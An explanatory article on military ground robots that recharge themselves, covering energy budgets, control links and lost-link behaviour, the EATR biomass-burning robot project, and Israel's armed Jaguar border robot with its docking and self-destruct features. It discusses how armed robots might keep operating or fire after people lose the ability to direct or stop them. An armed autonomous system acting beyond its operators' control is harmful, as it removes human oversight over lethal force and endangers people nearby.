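# Self-recharging military ground robots and the risk of losing control of them

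## What keeps a military ground robot running and under control

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), or ground robot, is a land vehicle with no driver aboard. A person may steer it remotely, or software may drive it for part of a trip. Armies use them mainly to carry supplies, bring back wounded soldiers, and lay or clear mines, though some carry machine guns.

The war in Ukraine has made ground robots ordinary equipment. Ukrainian forces ran more than 9,000 ground-robot missions in March 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*, and more than 25,000 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Few of these robots fire weapons. Tencore, the Ukrainian maker of the TerMIT tracked carrier, said in July that "a very small number" of its vehicles had combat roles, though combat missions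 were increasing every month, according to Rozouvan's *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*.

A ground robot normally depends on people for nearly everything, including charged batteries, steering, ammunition and spare parts. A few robots can drive to a charger and plug themselves in, and one American project set out to build a robot that would burn plants for fuel. Such designs have prompted a fear that an armed robot that can recharge or refuel itself might keep going when the people responsible for it can no longer direct or stop it. How reasonable this fear is depends on what the robot still needs people for, and calling it "autonomous" tends to obscure that.

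### Three things "autonomous" can mean

Energy autonomy is a robot's ability to obtain the energy it needs without a person refuelling it or changing its battery. *Dynamic Power Distribution and Energy Management in a Reconfigurable Multi-Robotic Organism* (Raja and Scholz, 2014) uses the term as a synonym for self-sufficiency. The paper is about small robot modules that connect to each other and share power. It lists the number of reachable power stations and the obstacles on the way to them among the outside conditions that limit self-sufficiency. So docking, which means driving to a charging point and connecting without human help, counts as energy autonomy, even though somebody has to keep the charger supplied.

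Driving autonomy is the ability to choose a route and follow it without an operator. The fire decision is the choice to use a weapon on a particular target, and it is separate from driving and detection.

Real machines can have one of these abilities with little or none of the others. In 2004 the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built EcoBot-II, a robot that ran for 12 days on eight dead houseflies, which microbes on board digested to make electricity. It could do little more than move towards light. A robotaxi drives itself through a city but depends on a depot for charging and has no weapon. A fixed gun defending a base can select incoming targets by itself, but it cannot move and runs on mains power.

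Raja and Scholz argue that autonomy in software cannot exist without autonomy at the physical level beneath it. That must be right for a robot operating over months, since its computer stops when the battery runs out. But the claim is too strong for a robot used for one afternoon, because a soldier can fit a fresh battery and leave the driving to software.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." (2023 wording, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The definition includes weapons that an operator can override. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* points out that it depends on the human role in choosing and attacking targets, not on technical sophistication.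 By this test, a robot that recharged itself for a year but needed a person's command for every shot would not be an autonomous weapon, while a bolted-down gun that selected and fired at targets by itself would be.

Other definitions exist, and no international forum has agreed on one. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) criticizes the routine use of "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" as interchangeable terms. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the American text within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the new definition should cover the software that fuses sensor data and picks targets, as well as the vehicle or drone that carries out the attack. On that view, a robot with a human driver could still be part of an autonomous weapon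 if software elsewhere had chosen its target.

### The energy balance

How long a robot can run is a matter of division:

endurance (hours) = stored energy (watt-hours) ÷ average power (watts)

A watt-hour is the energy that a one-watt device uses in an hour. Average power is hard to estimate because a robot draws power when standing still as well as when moving. *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions* (Fouad, Varadharajan and Beltrame, 2023) models the draw as the sum of a constant, a part proportional to speed and a part proportional to speed squared. The constant covers the computer, radio and sensors, which draw power for as long as the robot is switched on.

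The energy needed to move a vehicle like the TerMIT can be roughly estimated from its weight. It weighs 280 kg and carries up to 300 kg, according to the maker's figures in the Odessa Journal. *Limits to rover miniaturisation and their implications for solar system exploration* (2017) gives an energy use of about half a joule per kilogram per metre for a metre-scale wheeled vehicle on firm sand or gravel, and adopts one joule for design purposes. Segway's figures for a commercial robot base also work out at about one joule, as it quotes a maximum range of 25 km for a 52 kg base with a 380 Wh propulsion battery. At that rate, the 280 kg vehicle needs about 78 Wh per kilometre empty and 161 Wh fully loaded. A tracked vehicle in deep mud would need more.

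A "6T", a standard military vehicle battery, weighs 25 kg and stores 2,142 Wh, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Specialist Battery Solutions for Commercial & Military UAVs & Unmanned Systems*. If the vehicle carries one 6T and its electronics draw 80 W, it lasts almost 27 hours standing still, or two and a half hours driving unloaded at 10 km/h. The 80 W is the idle figure for a modelled lunar rover in *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions* (2023), and a battlefield robot could draw more or less.

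The TerMIT can also drive for much less time than it can operate. Its published specification lists up to 12 hours of operation, but its 20 km range allows only two hours of driving at the listed speed of 10 km/h. Reaching 20 km takes two batteries, and *TerMIT Drone and the Future of Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Ukraine*, from Ukraine's Arms Monitor, puts the range on one at 10 km. Mezha's *Tencore introduces updated TerMIT 2.0 ground drone with twice the performance* reported in October 2025 that a later version doubled the range to 40 km.

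Denser energy stores extend these times. Thangavelautham, Gallardo and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Hybrid Fuel Cells Power for Long Duration Robot Missions in Field Environments* that batteries forced robots to stop and recharge every few hours, while combustion engines ran longer but gave the robot away with noise, fumes and heat. They simulated a 7.8 kg walking robot with different power supplies of similar weight. In simulation, it ran for 9 hours on lithium-ion batteries and 88 hours on a hydrogen fuel cell paired with a small battery, after which someone would still have to bring more fuel.

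To do without that somebody, a robot has to meet a different condition, day after day:

energy gained per day ≥ idle use per day + (energy per kilometre × kilometres driven)

Sunlight is the obvious source to try. Full sun delivers about 1,000 W per square metre. A one-square-metre panel would yield 225 W if it converted 30% of that, as in the lunar study, and kept 75% of the output after real-world losses, the allowance in *Zephyron* (2026), a design study for a small solar-assisted rover. Assuming four hours of full sun a day, the panel would collect 900 Wh. Four hours is reasonable for a moderately sunny climate but far too many for a Ukrainian winter, and the 30% efficiency is generous, since ordinary commercial panels convert closer to 20%.

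| What the panel powers | Idle use per day | Left for driving | Distance per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary sensor drawing 5 W | 120 Wh | 780 Wh to spare | none needed |
| 280 kg vehicle, 20 W at rest, empty | 480 Wh | 420 Wh | 5.4 km |
| Same vehicle with a 300 kg load | 480 Wh | 420 Wh | 2.6 km |
| 280 kg vehicle, 80 W at rest | 1,920 Wh | shortfall of 1,020 Wh | 0 km |

The sensor collects more than seven times the energy it needs, and could keep running through several dull days on a modest battery. The vehicle can use up its entire daily 900 Wh without moving if its idle draw reaches 37.5 W, and a robot that must keep its cameras, computer and radio running all day can easily exceed that. Even with an idle draw of 20 W, it would need nearly eight days of charging for a single loaded trip of 20 km.

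The *Zephyron* design has the same problem at a smaller scale. Its panel supplies about 15 W in full sun, its electronics draw 5 W, and driving adds 35 W. Under a constant noon sun, it could drive 29% of the time indefinitely. With four hours of such sun a day, it would gain 60 Wh but need 120 Wh just to stay switched on, so even if it never drove, it would have to shut down for half of every day. These are calculated values, not field measurements. Mars offers a looser comparison, because the sun is weaker there and cautious navigation also slows a vehicle down. *Overcoming the Challenges of Solar Rover Autonomy* (Lamarre and Kelly, 2018) describes a planned solar rover that would have to cover a little over 150 metres per Martian day, and presents that as ambitious.

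A solar-powered ground robot is still possible. If it shut down most of the time and moved slowly forward when its battery filled, it could last until something broke. But it would be poor at delivering supplies, and it would travel slowly if its operators lost control of it.

A charger is the more practical source, but the robot must always keep enough energy to return to it. Fouad and colleagues developed a way for software to enforce this. A path planner supplies a route from the robot to its charger and keeps updating it. The software places a reference point on that route, at a position tied to the remaining energy, and makes the robot follow the point, so the robot moves toward the charger as its battery drains. At each instant, the controller selects the command closest to the one the mission calls for that still lets the robot reach the charger. The method worked in simulation and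 on a small wheeled rover. Its guarantee assumes that obstacles stay where they are, which is unlikely to hold on a road under shellfire.

### The control link and how it fails

A control link is the connection through which an operator sees and commands the robot. Ground robots use three kinds, and Ukrainian units often combine them.

Radio is the simplest control link, but it works less well near the ground, where hills, walls and trees stand between the antennas. L3Harris' *T7 Robotic System*, the specification of a bomb-disposal robot, lists a range of at least 1,000 metres with a clear line of sight and at least 300 metres without one. The TerMIT's maker claims a control radius of up to 20 km, but obstacles can reduce any such range. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, told the Ukrainian outlet ArmyInform that these obstacles make the radio environment far harder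 for ground robots than for aerial drones. An enemy can also jam the link by transmitting a stronger signal.

A fibre-optic cable trailed behind the robot carries the signal as light, so jamming has no effect. Its length limits how far the robot can go, and a blast, shrapnel or rough ground can cut the cable.

Satellite links, in Ukraine mostly SpaceX's Starlink, let an operator control a robot from any distance. A soldier interviewed in CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine’s Frontline* explained that the terminal needs GPS to work out its position and find the satellites, so heavy jamming can break the connection completely. Trees also get in the way, he said. Users can also lose access to the network. Russian crews cut off from Starlink reportedly had to steer their robots from handheld consoles nearby, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s ground drones lost Starlink*. Crews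 therefore keep radio backups and airborne relays. The soldier's unit also uses Wi-Fi bridges and mesh networks, in which each radio relays the others' signals.

Sooner or later the link drops anyway. What the robot does next is its lost-link behaviour, which its makers have to program beforehand:

- It can stop. This is the simplest choice and usually the safest for anyone nearby, but a stationary robot in view of enemy drones is unlikely to last.
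- It can go back, either to its base or to the last place where it had a signal. That requires a stored route, some means of knowing its own position, and enough charge.
- It can carry on with the mission, which requires software good enough to drive without a link.

Beskrestnov says that in current practice, a robot that loses its control channel either stops or enters an "uncontrolled state". He was describing a vehicle that is out of the fight and exposed, not one that pursues the mission alone.

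The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 limited what some armed robots could do if communications failed. The rule covered semi-autonomous weapons, whose operators choose the targets. If such a weapon was on an unmanned vehicle and lost communications, it must not select and attack targets by itself, except those an authorised operator had selected earlier. The robot could therefore still fire at those targets after losing contact.

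### Who is driving

Under remote control, a person steers the robot and operates its equipment throughout the mission. Under supervised autonomy, the robot moves or searches by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Both need a working link, although a supervised robot can tolerate a brief gap that would leave a remotely controlled one without a driver. A poor connection weakens supervision, and a lost one leaves the person unable to see what the robot is doing or stop it.

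News reports of "robot assaults" mostly describe remotely controlled machines. North of Dobropillya, in eastern Ukraine, three aerial drones and two ground vehicles with heavy machine guns killed a squad of five Russian soldiers with no Ukrainian infantry present. Human operators controlled all five machines (Noone, 2026, *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*).

In April 2026, after Ukrainian robots had captured a Russian position, the research organisation RAND judged that ground robots were "mostly still remotely operated" (*Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine*, 2026). They had some autonomous functions, but these tended to cover specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions on the operator's screen, while a person still did the driving. RAND expected the robots to matter most in support work for the foreseeable future.

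RAND's first reason is the terrain. Nearly all these robots use wheels or tracks, which are cheap, simple and easy to repair but cannot follow a soldier who climbs, jumps or wades. The second is the link, with the weaknesses already described. Self-driving would reduce the need for the link, but a battlefield is at least as hard to navigate as a city street, and doing so takes a great deal of computing. An army can put the computer on the robot, which makes an expendable machine expensive, or keep it elsewhere and send the results over the air, which makes the robot depend on the link again. Cost seems a less lasting obstacle than terrain, because computing gets cheaper every year but cheaper chips don't help a robot cross rough ground.

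### What would stop it first

When a robot stops for lack of one thing it depends on, its other dependencies stay hidden. If the crew of a TerMIT walks away halfway through a supply run, the robot halts almost at once for lack of commands, with most of its battery unused. If it has software that drives without a link, it runs until the battery is empty, some hours later. If it also has a charger it can reach by itself, it runs until it throws a track or somebody destroys it. If it carries a gun, the ammunition may run out well before any of that happens.

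Robots are often damaged early, even when people are helping them. In the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*, a Ukrainian officer said that in some conditions Russian drones and rough terrain stop robots from reaching their destination four times out of five. The soldier in CEPA's article guessed that 95 out of 100 missions like one evacuation along an exposed road would fail. Both figures are individual estimates for bad conditions, and a robot parked under cover far from the front would be much less likely to be damaged.

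A claim that a robot "can run indefinitely" therefore usually addresses only one of the things the robot depends on. For any particular machine, it is useful to ask what would stop it first if people stopped helping it: a lack of energy, connection, ammunition or repair, or damage.

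## EATR, the robot designed to burn plants for fuel

The Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR) was an American project to build a ground vehicle that would gather plants and burn them in an onboard furnace to generate its own electricity, so it would not need fuel deliveries or a charger. The project became famous in 2009 because of a false rumour that the robot would eat corpses.

Robotic Technology Inc., a small Maryland company, came up with the idea in 2003, according to its *Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR) Project*. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, funded the work through a small-business programme. Projects in the programme start as a concept in phase one, build a demonstration in phase two and try to become a product in phase three. EATR was in phase two, with a budget of $850,000, according to Biodiesel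 Magazine's *Biomass robot project progresses*. By comparison, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had spent three decades and more than $125 million on the control software that EATR was to borrow, as Scientific American's *Biomass-Fueled Robot to Chow Down On Veggies, Not People, Makers Insist* reported in July 2009.

Robert Finkelstein, the company's president, also directed the Intelligent Systems Laboratory at the University of Maryland. The company funded that laboratory to build the prototype, according to the University of Maryland. Cyclone Power Technologies, a Florida developer of steam engines, joined in January 2009 to supply the furnace and engine. Elbit Systems of America, a defence contractor, was to help with the robotic arm and the software for recognising fuel, according to ISRAEL21c. In his slides, *EATR*, Finkelstein (2010) counted Boeing as another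 partner and expected the US Forest Service to join. The Forest Service wanted a version with legs to search for invasive plants without leaving wheel tracks, according to Scientific American's *A Wandering, Plant-Eating Robot*.

### From plant to battery

Burning plants releases energy far faster than the microbes in EcoBot-II did, but a robot has to find a lot of fuel, cut it up and keep it dry.

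According to *Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robots*, a University of Maryland master's thesis (Zeilah, 2012), the vehicle was supposed to pause its mission when its batteries ran low and scan its surroundings for something to burn.

EATR was designed to recognise plants using cameras and a laser scanner. Robotic Technology Inc.'s patent application, *Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot and Associated Methodology of Operation*, lists the bands of light that distinguish plants from their surroundings. Chlorophyll absorbs red light, for example, while two mid-infrared bands help to measure moisture and identify rock and minerals. The laser scanner measures distance directly, so software can separate a tree from the forest behind it. The software then compares each object's size, shape, colour and texture with stored descriptions of objects such as trees, grass and rocks. It keeps checking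 these classifications, so an object classed as a tree loses that label if it moves.

The chlorophyll signal is strongest in living plants, which are wet and burn badly. Dead, dry wood is much better fuel but has little or no chlorophyll, so the software would have to rely more on shape, texture and the other bands to find it.

The Maryland prototype used simpler equipment than the patent application describes. Zeilah's parts list includes a laser scanner with a range of 5.6 metres, a video camera, a webcam and a laptop. The parts cost about $28,000 in total, including $20,000 for the robotic arm.

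Elbit's arm had six joints and a reach of 48 inches (1.2 metres). The laptop would locate an object's centre and calculate how each joint had to turn to reach it. A strain gauge on the gripper would confirm that the arm had picked something up and estimate its weight, which could help identify the material. The arm would then drop the object from a fixed position above a storage canister.

The designs differ in how the robot would cut plants to size. The patent application shows a chain saw beside the gripper, while Zeilah's design includes a wood chipper. Finkelstein also considered a brush mower that could handle saplings three inches thick, and a flexible trunk that would cut plants and suck in the pieces.

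From the canister, a feeder would move the chips into a burner. A sensor would measure oxygen in the exhaust so a controller could adjust the air supply. The fire would boil water, the steam would push the engine's pistons, and the engine would turn an alternator to charge the batteries. Cyclone's engine had six cylinders, used steam at up to 600°F (316°C) and could produce up to 18 horsepower, according to the press release in Engadget's *EATR's engine officially complete, and this robot's one step closer to reality* (2010). From that power, the alternator could generate up to 10 kW of electricity.

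Robotic Technology Inc. apparently planned to use a Stirling engine before it chose steam. The company's undated overview, *EATR*, specifies a Stirling engine, which heats and cools a sealed gas to move its pistons. The company's April 2009 presentation has a steam engine instead, so the overview probably dates from before the deal with Cyclone. Both types burn their fuel outside the cylinders, so they can use a wider range of fuels than a gasoline engine, which needs a fuel that it can ignite inside the cylinder.

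The engine in the proof-of-concept machine would only charge batteries for the sensors, the computer and the arm, not drive the wheels. Robotic Technology Inc. made the vehicle's movement an optional part of the demonstration and suggested that the equipment might sit on a trailer. The team could therefore have met its goal without showing that a vehicle could travel on the energy it gathered.

Zeilah's twenty 12-volt lead-acid batteries held about 12 kWh, enough to run the prototype's 470 W of electronics and arm for about a day. The charge controller on the parts list accepts only 500 W, a twentieth of the alternator's maximum. If all the charging went through that controller, almost no power would have been left to recharge the batteries while the electronics and arm were running.

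### How far on 150 pounds of wood?

The company's best-known figure was that the robot would travel 100 miles (161 km) on 150 lb (68 kg) of dry vegetation. But its published energy budget assumed that each kilowatt-hour of electricity would require 3 to 12 lb of dry vegetation and drive the robot 2 to 8 miles. At those rates, 150 lb would take the robot anywhere from 25 to 400 miles.

| Dry vegetation per kWh | Electricity from 150 lb | Share of the heat converted | Range at 2 miles per kWh | Range at 8 miles per kWh |
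|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 lb | 50 kWh | 17% | 100 miles | 400 miles |
| 6 lb | 25 kWh | 8% | 50 miles | 200 miles |
| 12 lb | 12.5 kWh | 4% | 25 miles | 100 miles |

The efficiencies in the middle column are based on Finkelstein's figure of about 2 kWh of heat per pound of dry wood. Three pounds then hold 6 kWh, so producing 1 kWh of electricity from them requires an efficiency of 17%. Zeilah's figure for eucalyptus with 11.5% moisture works out to 1.8 kWh per pound, which barely changes the result.

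Later calculations assumed a much better engine. Finkelstein's 2010 slides used 25% for converting heat to electricity, and Zeilah used 30%. Both figures look too high for the engine that Cyclone delivered. The share of heat that any engine can turn into work has an upper limit, which depends on its temperatures in kelvin:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (coldest temperature ÷ hottest temperature)

If steam at 600°F (589 K) condensed at water's normal boiling point (373 K), a perfect engine would convert 37% of its heat to work. The alternator delivered at most 10 kW from 18 horsepower (13.4 kW), which lowers the ceiling to about 27% even if no heat escaped through the exhaust. A cooler condenser would raise it somewhat, but small steam engines normally fall far short of the theoretical limit. Finkelstein's slides list an efficiency of more than 30% for Cyclone's technology, but with steam at up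 to 1,200°F, twice the figure for the delivered engine. Cyclone Power Technologies was more cautious with investors. In its *Form 10* (2011), a filing with the US financial regulator, the company claimed that its engines were more efficient than Stirling engines but added that this and similar claims were "still to be proven".

The earlier budget's efficiency range of 4% to 17% therefore seems more reliable. At those efficiencies, the engine would have needed 30 to 120 lb of dry wood an hour to produce 10 kW.

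The 2010 slides give only the optimistic end of the range, 100 miles on 150 lb for a vehicle like the Humvee, the US Army's standard light truck, and 400 miles for a very economical one. Finkelstein reached the first number by treating wood as if it were gasoline. A Humvee that gets 12 miles per gallon uses 8.3 gallons to cover 100 miles. That much gasoline and 150 lb of dry wood each hold about 300 kWh of heat. But the comparison works only if the steam engine is as efficient as a gasoline engine, which the slides put at 25–30%. With the efficiencies in the table, the same Humvee would travel 14 to 67 miles.

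Wet fuel shortens the range further. Finkelstein estimates that a pound of green vegetation holds 0.9 kWh and a pound of freshly cut vegetation 0.6 kWh, less than a third of the value for dry material. The Humvee would need 500 lb of freshly cut plants to travel its 100 miles, even with the generous assumption about its engine. The slides suggest drying the plants in a hopper with heat from the exhaust, or burning them on jets of air with the help of another fuel. A robot that regularly needed this other fuel would again depend on deliveries.

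Gathering would have used little energy if everything worked as planned. Finkelstein thought a harvesting system could take in 150 lb within about 15 minutes. Running a 10 kW mower and a 1 kW chipper for that long uses about 2.8 kWh, which is 22% of the electricity from the load at the worst conversion rate in the table and 6% at the best. The pace is harder to believe, at least for a robot with only an arm. To take in 10 lb a minute, the robot would have to find, grip and load a two-pound branch every 12 seconds, and it would have to keep moving unless 75 such branches were within reach.

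Biomass looks more useful for a machine that mostly stays put. Zeilah calculated that running the prototype's 470 W load for 24 hours would take 11.3 kWh, or about 10 kg of wood at 30% efficiency. Under the earlier budget, it would take between 15 and 61 kg. Finkelstein estimated in slides that 150 lb of dry vegetation would cover 1,000 hours on standby, which at 25% efficiency implies an average draw of 75 W. Even at 8% efficiency, the same 150 lb would last nearly two weeks at that draw. EATR would need about 3 to 11 lb of dry wood to match a sunny day's output from a square metre of solar panel. So a patch of woodland could supply far more power than a panel on the roof, provided the robot could keep collecting the wood.

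### The mission and the corpse rumour

In his slides, Finkelstein promised that EATR would be able to "occupy territory and perform missions with sensors or weapons indefinitely". Reconnaissance was the mission proposed most often, and Robotic Technology Inc. gave the mountains and caves of Afghanistan and Pakistan as examples of where EATR could do it. EATR might also carry soldiers' packs, evacuate the wounded or find fuel while its unit rested. One of the odder suggestions was that it could power a laser or microwave weapon, with about 50 lb of wood supplying enough energy to destroy a missile.

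The slides are vague about who would decide to fire. NIST's control software works in layers. A human commander supplies orders and rules of engagement, and a lower layer controls the individual vehicle, including "aiming and firing weapons". Finkelstein wrote that the software could support either full or supervised autonomy, but did not specify whether a person would have to approve each shot. The question did not arise in practice, because the Maryland parts list includes no weapon.

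Another proposed role, generating power for a unit's radios and other equipment, would have kept people closer to EATR. It would burn about a pound of dry plants per soldier per day, again assuming 25% efficiency, if each soldier drew a continuous 20 W. People could bring it the plants, in which case it would be a mobile generator that didn't have to find its own fuel.

On 7 July 2009, Cyclone announced that it had completed the first stage of its engine work, and called the fuel "biomass". Bloggers took this to include bodies on a battlefield, according to HeraldNet's *Web rumors of flesh eating robot test PR mettle*. Fox News, Fast Company and CNET repeated the idea online without checking with either company. DARPA wanted the record corrected, and on 16 July Cyclone issued a second press release.

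In a press release, Cyclone Power Technologies (2009) called the robot "strictly vegetarian" and listed its fuel as twigs, grass clippings and wood chips. The release also pointed out that desecrating the dead is a war crime, citing Article 15 of the Geneva Conventions. Harry Schoell, Cyclone's chief executive, made the more practical objection that a human body is mostly water and makes poor fuel. Figures for wet plants support this, since moisture alone can cut their usable heat by more than two-thirds.

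The companies' denial was believable. They planned for the robot to be "vegetarian", though its engine was not limited to plants. Finkelstein's own list of possible fuels includes chicken fat, as well as coal, kerosene and municipal rubbish. The restriction to plants would have come from EATR's recognition software, which was supposed to reject animal matter, rocks and metal, as Scientific American reported in 2010.

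### What the team built

The most visible progress was on the engine. Biodiesel Magazine reported that by July 2009, Cyclone had connected a steam generator to a compact furnace and produced enough steam to power its engine. Finkelstein expected to demonstrate the furnace and engine working together in April 2010. Cyclone planned to run the engine for several hundred hours with an alternator attached, then take it apart to check for wear.

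In March 2010, Cyclone delivered the complete power system to the University of Maryland. Finkelstein said in the press release that the next step, adding it to the robotic platform, would finish the DARPA contract. The slides from that June carry a second contract number and describe plans for an "enhancement" of phase two, including the design of an experimental prototype. DARPA would match any money that partners put into turning EATR into a product. In December, the equipment was still on a stationary test platform at the university. At that point, Finkelstein expected a mobile, foraging robot to be running in 2012.

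Zeilah's thesis, from that year, is the most detailed account of what the Maryland group built. The group taught the system to locate a tennis ball, then several objects at once, and then tried it on plants in a controlled setting and in two real scenes. Zeilah concluded that the system could accurately distinguish biomass from other objects and obtain it. The thesis also describes how to connect the arm and sensors to Cyclone's engine, but its results chapter has sections on scanning, arm movements and recognition, and none on running the engine or driving a vehicle.

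There is no known record of a complete EATR finding plants, cutting them, burning them and driving on the electricity. Components for most of these steps existed, and the team tested some of them. A robot would need every step to keep working in sequence, because a jammed chipper or a misidentified branch could stop the charging just as a shortage of wood could.

Cyclone's engine also remained unfinished after the press release called the system complete. In 2011, the company still listed the same model, the Waste Heat Engine, as in development and expected to finish it late that year. Two years later, it was working with Ohio State University on more durable bearings and valves, according to Cyclone Power Technologies' *Cyclone completes first phase of commercialization program* (2013). Worn bearings would strand a foraging robot even with plenty of fuel nearby. Cyclone's annual report for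 2013, *Form 10-K*, again listed the engine as in development, with sales to begin in 2014.

How the project ended is unclear. In 2015, Gizmodo's *Remember EATR, the Military Robot That Was Supposed to Eat Humans?* concluded that the plans had been scrapped "as far as we know". Robotic Technology Inc. still lists EATR among its current projects and describes it as "advancing" towards the next phase, on a page with a 2025 copyright notice. That wording probably dates from about 2010, because the company also says there that more partners will join Elbit and Boeing soon.

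## Jaguar, the armed border robot that drives to its own charger

The Jaguar is a six-wheeled electric robot armed with a machine gun. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) announced it in April 2021 for patrols along the Gaza border. Unlike EATR, it gets its energy from a charging station, which it can drive to by itself.

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), a state-owned arms company, developed the robot with the army over about a year and a half, The Jerusalem Post reported. It weighs 1.5 tons, according to The National Interest's *What Are Robot Soldiers Doing on the Gaza Border Wall?* (2021). Soldiers set a destination, and the robot computes a route and drives there, using dozens of sensors to avoid obstacles. It has headlights and a loudspeaker for addressing people near the fence.

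The gun is either a 7.62 mm MAG with 400 rounds or a lighter 5.56 mm Negev with 500. A stabilised mount lets it fire accurately on the move, and cameras on the mount can detect a person 1.2 km away by day and 800 m at night.

The army says a person decides whether to fire. In its announcement, *‘Jaguar’* (2021), the IDF promises observers and commanders "full operational control", and a soldier in an army video said that someone in the control room always handles a threat. The operator selects the target by touch, and the mount keeps the gun aimed as the target moves. But the journalist Arie Egozie, quoted in The National Interest, wrote that "pre-programmed scenarios" could let the Jaguar fire without a direct command.

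At the September 2021 launch of a larger robot, the REX MKII, IAI's Rani Avni said it was possible to make the weapon autonomous, but "the maturity of the system or the user is not there yet". The company was not offering customers that option, according to Israel Hayom's *IAI unveils armed robot to patrol volatile borders*. So the Jaguar may have had an autonomous function that the army did not use. With that function switched on, the Jaguar would meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

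The army also gave the robot a way to "self-destruct" if an enemy captured it, though it is unclear how this works. The National Interest describes a device that disables the robot so that nobody can recover its sensitive parts. The Jerusalem Post describes a signal that gives the robot's position to a drone, which can then destroy it from the air. The second method works only while the robot can still transmit.

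### On its own initiative or on command?

The self-charging claim comes from Lieutenant Colonel Nathan Kuperstein, then the army's head of autonomy and robotics for land forces, who said the Jaguar "even knows how to charge itself" and compared it to an iRobot robotic vacuum cleaner. Those vacuums return to their docks when the battery runs low or when the owner presses a button, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the Jaguar drives to its charger automatically or on an operator's command.

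Press reports differ on whether the Jaguar needs a command to recharge. According to The National Interest, it recharges at a station "with a simple command". According to the EurAsian Times, it "knows when to dock itself for charging". The first version seems somewhat more reliable because it comes in a detailed description of the vehicle, while the second is a loosely worded line in an article that relies on The National Interest for information about the battery. Neither article gives a source for its claim, and the software may well allow both.

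The difference would matter most if the control link failed. A Jaguar that needed a command to return to its charger would stay out until its battery ran down, while one that started the trip by itself could return, recharge and be ready to leave again without anyone in contact with it.

### How a robot docks

Docking begins with the decision to leave. The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, such as 30% of the battery, but this sends the robot back too early when it is near the station and may strand it when it is far away. A better rule estimates the cost of the return trip:

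reserve = (distance to charger × driving energy per kilometre) + (return time × idle power) + safety margin

The controller that Fouad and colleagues tested enforces a rule of this kind continuously.

The Jaguar stores over 16 kWh in several 6T batteries, according to their maker, Epsilor (2021). At one joule per kilogram per metre, the robot needs about 0.42 kWh to drive a kilometre. Suppose it travels at 10 km/h and its electronics draw 500 W, both guesses. Driving 10 km back to its charger then takes 4.7 kWh. If the software adds a 50% margin for mud, detours and failed docking attempts, the robot must turn back when it has 7 kWh left, or 44% of its battery.

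On these assumptions, the Jaguar could go about 14 km from its station and return safely. The Gaza fence is about 40 miles (64 km) long, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*. Covering all of it would take at least three stations if each robot returned to the station it left from.

There is no known public description of how the Jaguar finds its station and connects. A laboratory prototype from Moscow gives an idea of the work involved. Okunevich, Trinitatova and colleagues (2021), in *MobileCharger*, had a small charging robot drive to the machine that needed power, which reverses the usual roles but involves much the same steps:

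1. **Finding the contacts.** The robot with the low battery stops and radios its position. The charger goes there and searches within half a metre for the other robot's electrodes, then widens the search in steps to 2.5 metres. If it finds nothing, it returns to where it started.
2. **Aligning.** Software detects the electrodes in the camera image. The charger turns one degree at a time until they are in the centre, moves forward a centimetre and checks again. Five failed detections in a row end the attempt.
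3. **Connecting.** Once the electrodes are less than 11 cm away, the charger makes a final 4 cm move. Its actuator then presses its own electrodes against them, and magnets hold the two sets together.
4. **Checking.** The camera is now too close to measure the alignment, so pressure sensors estimate the tilt. On uneven ground, one electrode can touch two on the other robot and cause a short circuit. Charging starts only if the tilt is below a limit.

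The search for the electrodes succeeded in 83% of trials and took a minute on average. A robot that had to dock outdoors every day would need a higher success rate or repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 83% chance of success, three in a row would fail about once in 200 dockings, and a robot that docked three times a day would be stranded roughly every ten weeks. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because mud on the contacts could make all three fail, and somebody would have to go out and clean them.

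### Contacts, coils or a fresh battery

Contact charging is simple and wastes little energy, but it exposes bare metal to dirt and water. In wireless charging, an alternating current in a coil at the station creates a magnetic field, which drives a current in a second coil in the robot. The maker can seal both coils against the weather, but the robot still has to line them up, and the transfer generally loses more energy as the gap between them grows.

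With either method, the robot has to wait while its battery fills. The Moscow charger works at 22 volts and its electrodes can carry 18 amperes, so it can deliver about 400 W. At that rate, a Jaguar would need 40 hours for a full charge. A four-hour charge would require a 4 kW supply.

Swapping the battery removes most of the wait and so raises a robot's availability, the share of total time it spends at its task rather than being serviced or recharged. A robot that works for three hours and then charges for four is available 43% of the time. With a three-minute battery swap, it would be available 98% of the time, but it would need three batteries in rotation. The station would also need a mechanism to make the exchange, unless the robot had arms to do it.

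The army says the Jaguar watches the border 24 hours a day. If it charges through contacts or coils, then either several Jaguars take turns or the army counts a robot on its charger as being on watch.

### Contracts, trials and actual service

The best evidence that the Jaguar entered service dates from 2021. Shephard's *Jaguar prowls into action* reports that the army confirmed that year it was using the robot on the Gaza border, and that it planned to add sensors and weapons after an operational evaluation. In September, Israel Hayom carried an Associated Press report that the army was "currently using" it there. The Jaguars were supposed to let the army withdraw one battalion from the barrier, but it is unclear how many the army bought or whether the battalion ever left.

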